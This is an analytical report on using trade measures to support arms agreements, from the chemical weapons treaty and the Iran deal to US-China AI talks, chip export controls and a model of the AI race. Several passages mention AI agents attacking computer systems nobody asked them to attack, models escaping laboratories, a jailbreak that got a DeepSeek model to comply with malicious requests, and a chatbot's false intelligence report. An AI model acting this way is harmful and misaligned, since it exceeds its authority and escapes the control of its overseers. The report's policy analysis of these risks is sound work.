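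The American chemical industry estimated that it could lose up to $600 million a year in export sales if the United States did not join the Chemical Weapons Convention. That was around 1 percent of American chemical exports, which were then about $60 billion a year. The loss seems too small to explain why the industry campaigned for the treaty and volunteered for inspections, although a foreign customer who could not get one ingredient from an American supplier might well have taken the rest of the order elsewhere.

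The deadline added pressure. Hungary's ratification in October 1996, the sixty-fifth, started a 180-day countdown, and the treaty would come into force on April 29, 1997 with or without the United States. The Senate approved it on April 24. Companies would have had other reasons to support the treaty without the trade penalty, such as their reputation, but their main trade association put lost sales at the centre of its case, which is good evidence that the penalty persuaded the industry to support the treaty.

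The case is weaker evidence that the trade penalty swayed senators. The treaty passed with seven more votes than it needed, and the administration had made other concessions to win ratification. Shortly before the vote, President Bill Clinton agreed to merge the government's arms control agency into the State Department, a reorganisation that Jesse Helms, the treaty's leading opponent, had long demanded. Helms let the treaty reach the floor but voted against it. The trade penalty probably helped with ratification, but nobody can say whether the treaty would have failed without it.

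The trade ban has had much less effect on governments that had military reasons to stay out. Egypt, Israel and North Korea are still not members. Syria stayed out for more than a decade under the full ban, then joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes.

An AI agreement could do the same by barring members from selling advanced chips or chipmaking machines to non-members. Few companies make either, so the penalty would be severe, and it would also affect countries that want data centers but have no AI industry to inspect. The ban might conflict with trade law. Limão notes that the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals also uses the threat of trade restrictions, and that some such measures conflict with world trade rules. Governments would probably invoke the national security exception.

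### The Australia Group

The countries that restricted trade with outsiders also kept restricting it with fellow members. The Australia Group began in 1985, after Iraq attacked Iran with chemical weapons made from ingredients bought from Western companies. Its members, now 42 countries and the European Union, agree informally on lists of chemicals, germs and equipment that need an export licence. If one member refuses a sale, the others are expected to consult it before making the same sale.

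Iran, Cuba, Pakistan and others have long argued that these controls break treaty promises. Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention bars members from keeping restrictions among themselves that are incompatible with the treaty's obligations and impede peaceful trade in chemicals. Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention similarly provides for exchanging equipment and avoiding harm to economic development. These countries argue that a state that has renounced the weapons and accepted inspections has earned normal trade and should not be judged again by a group of exporting countries.

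The Group's members reply that both treaties also forbid helping anyone to acquire the weapons, and that governments use licences to avoid doing so by accident. They add that they refuse few sales. The number of refusals understates licensing's effect, because some buyers and sellers never seek a licence, but no one has shown a large loss of legitimate trade.

The treaty's text doesn't settle the matter, because each side can read "incompatible with the obligations" in its own favor. The critics' case is stronger on the history. In August 1992, near the end of the chemical negotiations, Australia's ambassador told the other delegations that Group members would review their controls, with the aim of removing them for treaty members that fully complied. That statement helped reassure developing countries about the final text. The Group kept its controls, and in 1997 the US Senate made its approval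 conditional on the president certifying that the treaty would not weaken them.

A promise of freer trade helped countries agree on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the governments that made the promise kept it only in part. The dispute has soured meetings ever since, and it was among those that troubled the failed protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention. Still, no country has left the chemical treaty, which has 193 members. India, once a critic of the export controls, joined the Australia Group in 2018. A government that encourages others to join an AI agreement by talking of easier access to chips should expect the same dispute, and would be wise to write down which controls will end and when.

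### The trade agreement of 1972

Linkage also depends on who controls the reward. Musgrave describes how President Richard Nixon got Japan to limit its textile exports by tying the issue to the return of Okinawa, which American forces had occupied since 1945. Nixon faced similar textile competition from Taiwan and had similar leverage over it, but refused to make the same link. Musgrave concludes that a president's freedom may matter more for resisting a linkage than for forcing one. The US-Soviet trade agreement is a case in which a president could not resist a linkage.

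In May 1972 Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the first agreements limiting missiles and missile defences, known as SALT I. Five months later the two countries signed a trade agreement. Washington was to cut tariffs on Soviet goods to the rates it gave most other countries, and Moscow was to settle its wartime debts, though most of the payment depended on the lower tariffs. Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger hoped that trade would give Moscow a stake in good behaviour.

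Only Congress could lower the tariffs. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik added a condition that communist countries must let their citizens emigrate, aimed mainly at Moscow's treatment of Soviet Jews. President Gerald Ford signed it into law in January 1975, along with a separate cap of $300 million on new government-backed credit over four years. Within two weeks the Soviet government refused to put the trade agreement into force. Jewish emigration fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975.

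Arms control continued after the trade agreement collapsed, and the SALT I limits stayed in place. Ford and Brezhnev had agreed on the outline of a second treaty at Vladivostok in November 1974, while Congress was considering the amendment, and the two sides kept negotiating the treaty. Their hardest disputes were about American cruise missiles and a Soviet bomber. The two countries signed SALT II in June 1979, but the Senate never voted on it because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December.

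The chronology is fairly good evidence that losing the trade deal did not end the arms talks. The loss probably made them harder by persuading Moscow that it could not rely on a president's trade promises, but this effect is difficult to separate from those of Nixon's resignation and the rivalry in Africa. There is also little evidence that trade was needed to reach SALT I, which both sides wanted for military reasons. The arms agreements survived partly because nobody had made them legally dependent on the tariffs.

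### The Iran deal

Iran's main gain from the 2015 nuclear deal was relief from trade sanctions, which had cut its oil exports by about half since 2011. In return, Iran reduced its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,000, shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia and accepted closer inspection. In January 2016, after inspectors confirmed these steps, the United States, the European Union and the United Nations lifted most of their nuclear-related sanctions.

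The deal also used trade for verification, through a monitored purchasing channel. Any country whose companies wanted to sell Iran listed nuclear-related goods had to submit the proposed sale to the UN Security Council. A working group of the countries in the deal reviewed it, normally within 20 working days, and the seller's government or the inspectors could check how Iran used the goods. Companies proposed only a few dozen sales in the first years, so the channel produced little trade.

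The channel was valuable because it made buying listed goods any other way a violation. Before the deal, a customs officer who found a shipment of special valves had to work out whether they were for a secret plant or a dairy. Afterwards, if the valves were on the list, the officer only had to check whether the purchase had gone through the channel. An AI agreement could do the same for chips. Smuggling chips into China breaks only American law today, but if both governments had agreed on a channel, a chip bought outside it would be evidence that someone was breaking the agreement, whatever the chip was for.

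International inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was complying with the nuclear limits. On May 8, 2018, President Donald Trump nevertheless withdrew the United States from the deal and restored the sanctions, objecting that the limits would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles and its conduct in the region. Iran stayed within the main limits for about another year while Britain, France and Germany looked for ways to keep trade going, but most of their companies left Iran to protect their American business. In July 2019 Iran exceeded the caps on its uranium stockpile and enrichment level, and by 2021 it was enriching to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and UN sanctions returned that September.

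Trade measures helped to bring about the Iran nuclear deal and keep it in place, and later ended it. The evidence is the strongest of any case here, because Iran complied while sanctions relief lasted and stopped once it was clear that the relief would not return. Sanctions were not the only reason for the deal, since Washington had also dropped its demand that Iran give up enrichment altogether. Their role in the deal's collapse is clearer. Iran had already shipped its uranium abroad, while an American president could restore the sanctions without asking Congress.

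### Who can take the reward back

The cases differ most in who held the trade term and how easily they could change it.

| Trade term | Who could withdraw or change it | Effect on the arms agreement | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology for treaty members | Each supplier government | Helped to reach it, and sometimes to keep it | Moderate |
| Ban on chemical trade with non-members | The members jointly, by amending the treaty | Helped with US ratification | Good for industry's support, weaker for the Senate |
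| Promise to review Australia Group controls | The Group's members | Helped to reach the chemical treaty, then strained it | Moderate |
| Lower US tariffs on Soviet goods | US Congress | Little visible effect on the arms talks | Moderate |
| Sanctions relief for Iran | US president, for American sanctions | Helped to reach and keep the deal, then broke it | Strong |

The penalty on chemical trade lasted because it was part of the treaty, and no single government could lift or reimpose it. A treaty ban on selling chips to non-members would have the same advantage. Tariff cuts and export licences between the United States and China would not, because one government can reverse them, sometimes overnight.

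Two rivals could limit the damage from a broken deal by exchanging things that are equally easy to take back. If the United States issues chip licences for a year at a time, China can admit inspectors for a year at a time too, and neither is far ahead if the other stops. A full declaration of where China keeps its chips cannot be taken back, so China would have reason to want something equally permanent in return, such as chips already delivered. Washington would have to include those chips when judging whether China has enough for a secret training run.

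## Trade disputes and AI safety talks between the United States and China, 2024 to 2026

Neither the United States nor China has disclosed exchanging a trade concession for an AI safety commitment. Since 2024, however, the two governments have held AI talks during trade disputes, once on the same day as a tariff increase and lately through the officials who also handle trade.

| Date | Trade and technology measures | AI talks |
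|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | US raises tariffs on Chinese electric cars, chips and other goods | First official AI meeting, in Geneva |
| November to December 2024 | US restricts high-bandwidth memory; China bans exports of three chipmaking metals to the US | Biden and Xi agree that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons |
| 2025 | Tariffs peak at 145 and 125 percent; China restricts rare earths; truce at Busan in October | None |
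| May 2026 | US sanctions Chinese companies and accuses Chinese groups of copying AI models | Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to start official AI talks |
| September 2026 | US agencies accuse six Chinese AI companies of copying models; truce gets two more months | First AI dialogue under Trump; plan for an incident channel |
| November 2026 | US restricts Chinese companies' remote access to chips | Trump and Xi discuss AI in Shenzhen; Bessent announces an understanding on military AI |

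### From Geneva to Busan

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI. Diplomats and security officials from both countries met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The Americans raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The meeting went ahead even though Biden announced higher tariffs that day on about $18 billion of Chinese imports, including an increase from 25 to 100 percent for electric cars. The two sides issued no joint statement and never held a second round of talks.

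Six months later, on November 16, 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. American officials had publicly asked China for such a pledge that spring, so diplomacy achieved something while the chip controls were in force. Both governments gave up little by agreeing, since neither was known to want a computer to make that decision, and neither can check what the other's launch system would do. On December 2 the United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China. The next day China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers use, but neither government withdrew the nuclear pledge.

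The trade dispute became much worse in 2025. By April, American tariffs on most Chinese goods had reached 145 percent and Chinese tariffs on American goods 125 percent. China also began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, metals used in the strong magnets inside cars, missiles and disk drives. Some carmakers soon ran short of magnets. In May the two governments cut the new tariffs to 30 and 10 percent, and in July Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chip in China again. Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said the H20 decision was part of the deal on magnets.

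The truce nearly collapsed that autumn. Washington issued its Affiliates Rule in September, and in October China extended its rare-earth controls to foreign products containing small amounts of Chinese material. Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff. When he met Xi in Busan, South Korea, on October 30, both sides suspended their newest measures for a year, though China kept the licensing system it had created in April.

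No official AI dialogue took place in 2025. The talks planned for September 2026 would be the first under Trump, according to Quartz (2026). The trade war may explain the gap, but the new administration also had little interest in AI safety. Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, two months before the tariffs peaked, that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety.

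### Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and he and Xi agreed to launch government talks on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) described the broader aim as a "constructive relationship of strategic stability".

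Relations were hostile around the time of the visit. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists American sanctions on three Chinese firms for supplying satellite images that helped Iran strike US forces, and on refineries that bought Iranian oil. Beijing told companies not to comply with the sanctions. The White House had also just issued its memorandum accusing Chinese groups of distillation. China still had a commercial reason to go ahead with the visit. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) concluded that Beijing wanted to prolong the trade truce and head off new tariffs and export controls.

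The accusations continued on September 8, when three American agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of distillation, according to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the talks. On September 20 Vice Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, for eight hours at JPMorgan's headquarters in New York. Greer said that chip export controls were not on the agenda.

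Two days before that meeting, CNN had reported a near miss from the spring, which Huxiu retells. An American military analyst used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the report and stopped it. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's Foreign Ministry said it was unaware of the matter. Huxiu suggests from the dates that the story led to the incident channel. The story may have made the case for a channel more vivid, but the two governments had planned the AI talks since at least July, and neither has publicly connected the channel to the story.

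Xi visited the White House on September 24. By the end of the visit, the governments had announced the AI dialogue and the incident channel and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) reports that they extended their trade truce by only two months. Bessent said China had bought the soybeans it promised but was behind on $17 billion of other farm goods, and American officials complained that too few rare earths were arriving.

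The AI talks faced their most direct test from a trade dispute in November. Washington issued its rule on remote access to chips on November 16, three days before Trump and Xi were due to meet. Beijing denounced the rule, but Xi still greeted Trump at the airport, which he had done for no other foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The leaders met for an hour on November 19 and discussed AI. EconoTimes reported in *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) that their meetings that day brought no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology.

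It is unclear whether the AI dialogue met again in November as promised. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a November 24 essay by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri on what the dialogue should discuss next, still described the session as scheduled for that month. Neither government appears to have announced that it took place. Caixin also reported on November 24 that the United States had put Megaspeed and other Southeast Asian companies on its export blacklist.

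Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The tariff truce expires on January 10, 2027, leaving them less than a month after the summit to extend or replace it. Work on the truce would take their attention away from any new AI commitment.

### What both governments have confirmed

| Subject | Confirmed by both governments | Reported by one side |
|---|---|---|
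| Nuclear weapons (November 2024) | Humans should control the decision to use them | |
| AI dialogue (September 2026) | They will discuss AI's risks and benefits | |
| Incident channel (September 2026) | They will set one up | US proposal to cover incidents that threaten national security |
| Name of the technology (September 2026) | | US: both leaders agreed to call it "super intelligence" |
| Military AI (November 2026) | | US: humans should take part in any military decision that AI makes |

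The Chinese texts undermine the minor American claim about the name. Beijing's September statement used only "AI". In *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), the Chinese state news agency's readout of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump speaks of "super intelligence" and Xi of "artificial intelligence". So Beijing uses Trump's term only when reporting what he said.

The understanding on military AI matters more. Bessent announced it on American television the day after the meeting. The Chinese readout does not mention military decisions. In it, Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. This is compatible with Bessent's account but much vaguer, and could apply to civilian as well as military AI.

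Official readouts often leave things out, so the omission does not show that Bessent invented the understanding. But because only an American official has described the promise, China could later deny making it, and it would be hard to accuse China of breaking it. The 2024 nuclear pledge has a firmer basis because both governments published nearly the same sentence.

Both governments want an incident channel, but they have not said what it is for. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out that the White House did not define an incident. A national security test would probably cover an AI agent that attacks a power grid. It might not cover an agent that escapes from a laboratory and does no damage, although a warning about such an escape might help prevent an attack. Huxiu reports that the two sides had not settled who would judge whether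 a threat was serious, and that China did not want the United States to set the threshold alone.

Some people in Beijing wanted more precise terms. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites a person close to the Chinese negotiators who said that time had been short in September and that the two sides would take up specifics in November. The account proposed agreeing on what counts as a major risk, which incidents each side must report and how quickly, and what would happen if one of them failed to report. Agreeing on consequences for failing to report would be a first step towards verification, but neither government has published terms on any of these points. The two governments also gave slightly different dates for the next session, with China promising it "in" November and the United States "by" November.

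### Why trade officials run the AI talks

Diplomats and security officials led the Geneva meeting in 2024. In 2026 He and Bessent, who lead their countries' trade negotiations, also led the AI dialogue. China's Commerce Ministry said that the two had held it within the economic and trade consultation mechanism and that follow-up work would use the same mechanism, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*.

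The main advantage of discussing AI safety through trade talks is that trade officials already meet. The New York session was the eighth round of trade consultations, so no one had to create a new forum or find senior people willing to attend. Before the summit, Bessent also worked on the incident channel and American officials announced the plan. Kelly and colleagues argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before the first AI crisis, and the trade talks have given them one.

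The same arrangement could end the AI dialogue if the trade talks collapse. No treaty or announced agreement links the two, but officials who stop meeting about tariffs would also stop meeting about AI unless someone arranged another forum. The risk is greatest when the trade truce is about to expire, as it is now.

Negotiating both subjects also affects what the negotiator wants. Bessent says the military understanding has nothing to do with competition, which is a reasonable description of its content, but he also bargains over tariffs and defends the chip controls. When he announced the understanding in an interview, he said American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. An official about to close a large trade deal might also hesitate to raise an embarrassing AI incident, though nobody has shown that this has happened.

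Trade negotiators are an odd choice to run an emergency line for AI incidents, because whoever runs it must answer at night, understand a technical report about an escaped model, and reach the people who can shut the model down. Huxiu found that China had not clearly said who would take the calls. Treasury and commerce officials could reasonably set up the line and then hand it to agencies that deal with AI security every day.

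### What one sequence can prove

Four American actions in 2026 could have given Beijing a reason to refuse to talk about AI:

- the sanctions and copying accusations around the Beijing summit;
- the June order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's strongest models;
- the September accusations against six Chinese companies;
- the November chip rule.

The talks survived all four restrictions. This makes it unlikely that new restrictions usually end AI talks, but it is consistent with a one-in-five risk each time. If each restriction had an independent 20 percent chance of ending the talks, they would survive all four about 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). If the chance were 50 percent, they would survive only about 6 percent of the time.

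Officials can delay or drop a measure they think would wreck a summit, so the measures they announce before summits tend to be ones they expect the other side to tolerate. Washington had already suspended the Affiliates Rule as part of the trade truce, so nobody knows how the AI talks would have gone with that rule in force.

China breaks off talks when it considers a dispute serious enough. In July 2024 it suspended consultations on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The survival of the AI talks is therefore somewhat significant, since Beijing did not suspend them over chip controls. It may regard those controls as a smaller offence than arms sales to Taiwan. It may also want to protect the trade truce by avoiding a quarrel in a forum that the trade negotiators run. The suspension of the nuclear consultations did not prevent progress elsewhere, as Xi agreed to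 the pledge on AI and nuclear weapons four months later.

It is just as hard to say why the talks have produced so little. One explanation is that economic rivalry has left each government unwilling to expose its industry. Another is that the American administration dislikes international rules on AI whatever China does. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, welcomed the dialogue in September but, as Stan reports, warned against any "drift toward global governance". Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that at Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control. Trump and Kratsios could hold these views even if the United States had no export controls.

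The United States and China agreed to start talks in May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos. Worry about models like it could have led both governments to agree even as their trade dispute made cooperation harder. One pair of countries and a handful of meetings are too few to separate the effects of fear of AI, trade, elections and the presidents' personal relationship.

### Keeping safety talks apart from export controls

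Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who wants tighter chip controls, would keep those controls out of safety talks. MacCarthy and Schonander would likewise leave out the issue of Chinese access to American models. People who disagree about how hard to press China can therefore agree to keep such disputes out of safety talks.

They argue that some safety measures are worth adopting without concessions in return. If an AI agent that escapes in Shanghai could attack American banks, and one that escapes in San Francisco could attack Chinese banks, both governments gain from exchanging warnings, so neither has to offer chips to get the other to take part. Keeping trade and safety talks separate also stops either side from threatening to close the incident channel whenever it loses an argument about trade. The SALT talks continued after the US-Soviet trade agreement failed, which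 suggests that this separation can work.

American negotiators have largely followed this approach, and some Chinese observers see it as a way for Washington to get what it wants without giving anything in return. In July 2026, Asia Times quoted a Chinese commentator named Chen, who complained that the United States would not compromise on the issues China cares about most, access to technology and export controls. He accused it of using the talks to write global AI rules that would hold other countries back permanently. He also called Trump's friendliness a tactic for the November midterm elections and predicted that containment would become more obvious afterwards.

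That prediction was half right. The chip rule came less than two weeks after the election, but Trump stayed interested in Beijing. He flew to Shenzhen, discussed AI with Xi and planned another meeting in December. Officials preparing a complicated rule on data centers may also have had reasons for its timing unrelated to the election.

Chinese officials express the same suspicion more carefully. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 tied governance to export controls by opposing both technological monopolies and unilateral measures that disrupt the AI supply chain. On November 16, after the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration on AI, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning objected to closed, exclusive groups, according to Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026). Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026) reports that her colleague Guo Jiakun offered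 in September to keep talking with Washington but also wanted the United Nations to play the central role. Beijing has more allies against American restrictions at the United Nations than in talks with Bessent.

The suspicion has some basis. American officials openly want to slow China's AI industry, and a rule requiring costly safety tests could do that if Washington designed it to. Incident warnings could not slow the industry, because they don't restrict China's access to chips or limit its products. That may be why Beijing agreed to them so readily.

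Safety talks are harder to keep separate from trade disputes when the proposed cooperation is more demanding. The two governments could set up a hotline without discussing export controls, but a chip register would force them to negotiate over those controls, because owners who declared smuggled chips would need an amnesty.

### Acting in parallel

Sheehan's proposal for "AI safety in parallel" avoids bargaining between the two governments. A trade dispute could stop them from comparing methods, but it would give neither a reason to drop its own safety rules, because neither would have adopted them as a favour to the other.

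In an essay in Caixin, Abiri argues that an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong, so the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a powerful system. The United States and China could each set those requirements in their own law and then compare them, without cross-border inspections.

Parallel action is weakest where a safety measure is expensive. If American companies had to delay every strong model by three months for testing, they would want to know whether Chinese companies were doing the same, and they could not learn that from an exchange of methods. Parallel action also requires both governments to want rules at home. Kratsios objects to global control of AI, which parallel action would not involve, but Trump's complaint in Shenzhen was about regulation in general. A government that thinks testing rules slow its industry will not adopt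 them just because nobody has asked for anything in return.

### Trading chips or market access for safety

In *Chips for Peace* (2024), the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe proposed an exchange modelled on Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered nuclear technology for civilian use. The United States and its allies would regulate dangerous AI at home, share the benefits of AI with countries that joined them, and use their control of the chip supply to stop outsiders from undercutting the rules. O'Keefe designed the offer mainly for allies and countries without large AI industries. A version for China would have to go further, because China already has a chip industry and doubts that American supplies will last.

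Baker and colleagues suggest a narrower exchange, in which limits on how China uses American chips would replace bans on selling them. This would suit rivals better, but the inspection technology it needs does not exist yet, so Washington would have to deliver the chips first and verify their use later.

Chinese demand for chips may also give the United States little leverage, as the scarcity of H200 orders suggests. If Beijing values independence more than supply, it will not concede much for access. It might still make concessions in return for measures that help Chinese companies directly, such as an end to the blacklisting of their suppliers or permission to rent chips abroad.

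The United States has already shown, with the H20 chip and the Affiliates Rule, that it will bargain with export controls. It has used them to obtain minerals and trade peace, and once it has made a concession in exchange for magnets, it cannot use the same concession to obtain a safety commitment.

Trade officials have reasons to keep putting trade in goods ahead of AI safety. Soybean purchases please farmers, and a shortage of magnets can stop a car factory within weeks. A verified limit on AI training would protect against a harm that may never come, and it would require both governments to give up some secrecy. An adviser at a Washington consultancy told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chips and could help build trust. But farm trade does not give either government a reason to open its data centers to inspectors.

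## Whether a protected lead makes AI development safer

Some supporters of chip export controls would not trade them for a safety agreement because they regard the controls themselves as a safety measure. They argue that slowing Chinese laboratories gives American ones time to be careful. Critics reply that a government protecting a lead acts as if it is in a race, and that its rival will do the same.

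### The case for staying ahead

In *2028* (May 2026), Anthropic predicts that if Chinese laboratories catch up with American ones, firms in both countries will release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. The company wants Washington to close gaps in chip controls and stop the copying of American models, which it thinks could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It also expects safety talks with China to go best while the American advantage is large.

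Anthropic adds that Chinese laboratories take fewer precautions. In 2025 only three of the 13 leading ones had published any safety test results, and none had disclosed tests of whether their models would help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When the American institute CAISI used a common jailbreak, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures are good evidence that the safeguards were weaker, but they don't explain why. If Chinese developers test less because they are behind and short of chips, keeping them behind will not make them more careful.

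That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a plan based on this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm of agents could do far more damage within six to twelve months. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies then agree to limit their pace, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, if developers spent it on safety research.

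According to the summary of the essay in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), democracies following this plan can slow down only by as much as their companies are ahead, because Chinese projects would overtake them if they slowed further. Export controls would extend the lead and so allow a longer slowdown. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, therefore wants to coordinate with China "while also holding the line on export controls", and rejects a pause partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

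Anthropic has a commercial interest in a protected lead, since it competes with cheap Chinese models. That is a reason to check its figures, though its argument could still be right. The argument also depends on the extra time being enough to make AI safe. Amodei believes that careful developers can make the risks very small, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

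### The case that the contest is the danger

*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry called the September essay "further proof" that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei accepts the need to cooperate with China eventually, yet wants to slow China down and widen the American lead in the meantime. This is a real difficulty, because a government asked to slow down voluntarily by people who are also trying to force it to slow down will wonder what it gains by agreeing.

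Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei never explains what a lead consists of. Having a better model doesn't give a country drones or people trained to use them. Bauschard also cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan or sabotage the American effort before its lead became permanent.

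Another critique, *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, disputes the threat itself. It points out that authoritarian rule concerns how a country treats its own people, while the relevant question is whether it is aggressive towards others. The distinction is fair, but Amodei's worry is only partly about how China is governed. He also fears that a country with a decisive lead could dominate others militarily, which it could do even without a history of aggression. For the same reason, Chinese officials could fear an American lead without thinking badly of American democracy.

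Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would reverse Amodei's order in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then to negotiate. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing, while trying to slow China too. Controls are therefore a fallback even for an advocate of pausing, and he and Amodei disagree largely about what to try first.

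The history of nuclear arms control has evidence for both sides. In 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, it proposed international control of nuclear technology. The Soviet Union refused, demanded that the Americans destroy their bombs first, and tested its own bomb in 1949. The first limits on long-range missiles came in 1972, after the Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in land-based missile launchers. By then each country could also count the other's silos by satellite, so parity may not have been the reason. The 1963 ban on most nuclear tests came when the United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, so a country can evidently negotiate successfully from far ahead, at least for a treaty that needs no inspectors.

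### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of teams competing to create the first powerful AI, and shows how a team's lead and hostility between teams each affect safety.

Each team has some ability and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is its enmity, which ranges from 0 (the rival's safe victory is as good as its own) to 1 (it is as bad as a disaster).

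Take two teams that know each other's abilities, with the leader ahead by D. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. The follower can win only by choosing a level just below s − D, which gives it an expected value of almost s − D. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e) × s. It will therefore undercut the leader when

s − D > (1 − e) × s, which simplifies to s > D / e

As long as the leader wins, its own expected value is s, so it wants to be as safe as it can without provoking the follower. It chooses

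s = the smaller of 1 and D / e

If the lead, D, is at least as large as the follower's enmity, e, the leader can take every precaution. If the lead is smaller, the leader cuts corners, and the risk of disaster is 1 − D/e.

Suppose export controls double the lead from 0.1 to 0.2 but also double enmity from 0.4 to 0.8. The leader's safety stays at 0.25 (0.1/0.4 before and 0.2/0.8 after), so the chance of disaster stays at 75 percent. These numbers are invented, and only the comparison between them is meaningful.

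| | Lead D | Enmity e | Leader's safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Lead doubles | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Enmity doubles | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.125 |
| Both double | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 |

In this model, a policy makes the leader safer only if it increases the lead by a larger proportion than it increases enmity. Enmity can't exceed 1, so if it is already 0.8 it can rise by at most a quarter, and controls that doubled the lead would have to help. The argument for protecting a lead is therefore persuasive if Beijing already sees an American victory as almost as bad as catastrophe, but weaker if Beijing would find one tolerable, because enmity could then rise by a larger proportion.

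The formula includes the follower's enmity but not the leader's. While the United States leads, the relevant enmity is how much Chinese decision-makers dread an American victory, which denying them chips might affect. American hostility to China would matter in the same way if China were ahead.

*Racing to the precipice* also finds that teams can take greater risks when they know more about each other's abilities. Suppose two teams with enmity of 0.8 have abilities that are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither knows either ability, both choose safety of 0.625, and the disaster risk is 37.5 percent. If both abilities are public, the average risk is about 59 percent, because the leader often discovers that the follower is close behind. A chip register would make abilities more public, so it would be a poor idea without some agreement about what happens once they are known.

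### What the model leaves out

In this model the teams cannot make agreements. If they could, and both promised full safety in the case shown in the first row of the table, the leader would still win, with no risk of disaster. Its expected value would rise from 0.25 to 1, and the follower's from 0.15 to 0.6.

But the follower would be tempted to cheat. It could win by lowering its safety to just below 0.9, which would raise its expected payoff from 0.6 to 0.9. In general its gain from cheating is (1 − D) − (1 − e), or e − D. That is 0.3 at the starting point and 0.6 when the lead and enmity have both doubled. Without an agreement these two situations are equally dangerous, but under an agreement the follower gains twice as much by cheating in the second, so inspectors would have to catch a larger share of attempts. If only the lead doubles, the gain falls to 0.2. A larger lead can therefore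 make an agreement easier to keep and an unregulated race safer, provided the follower's enmity doesn't grow.

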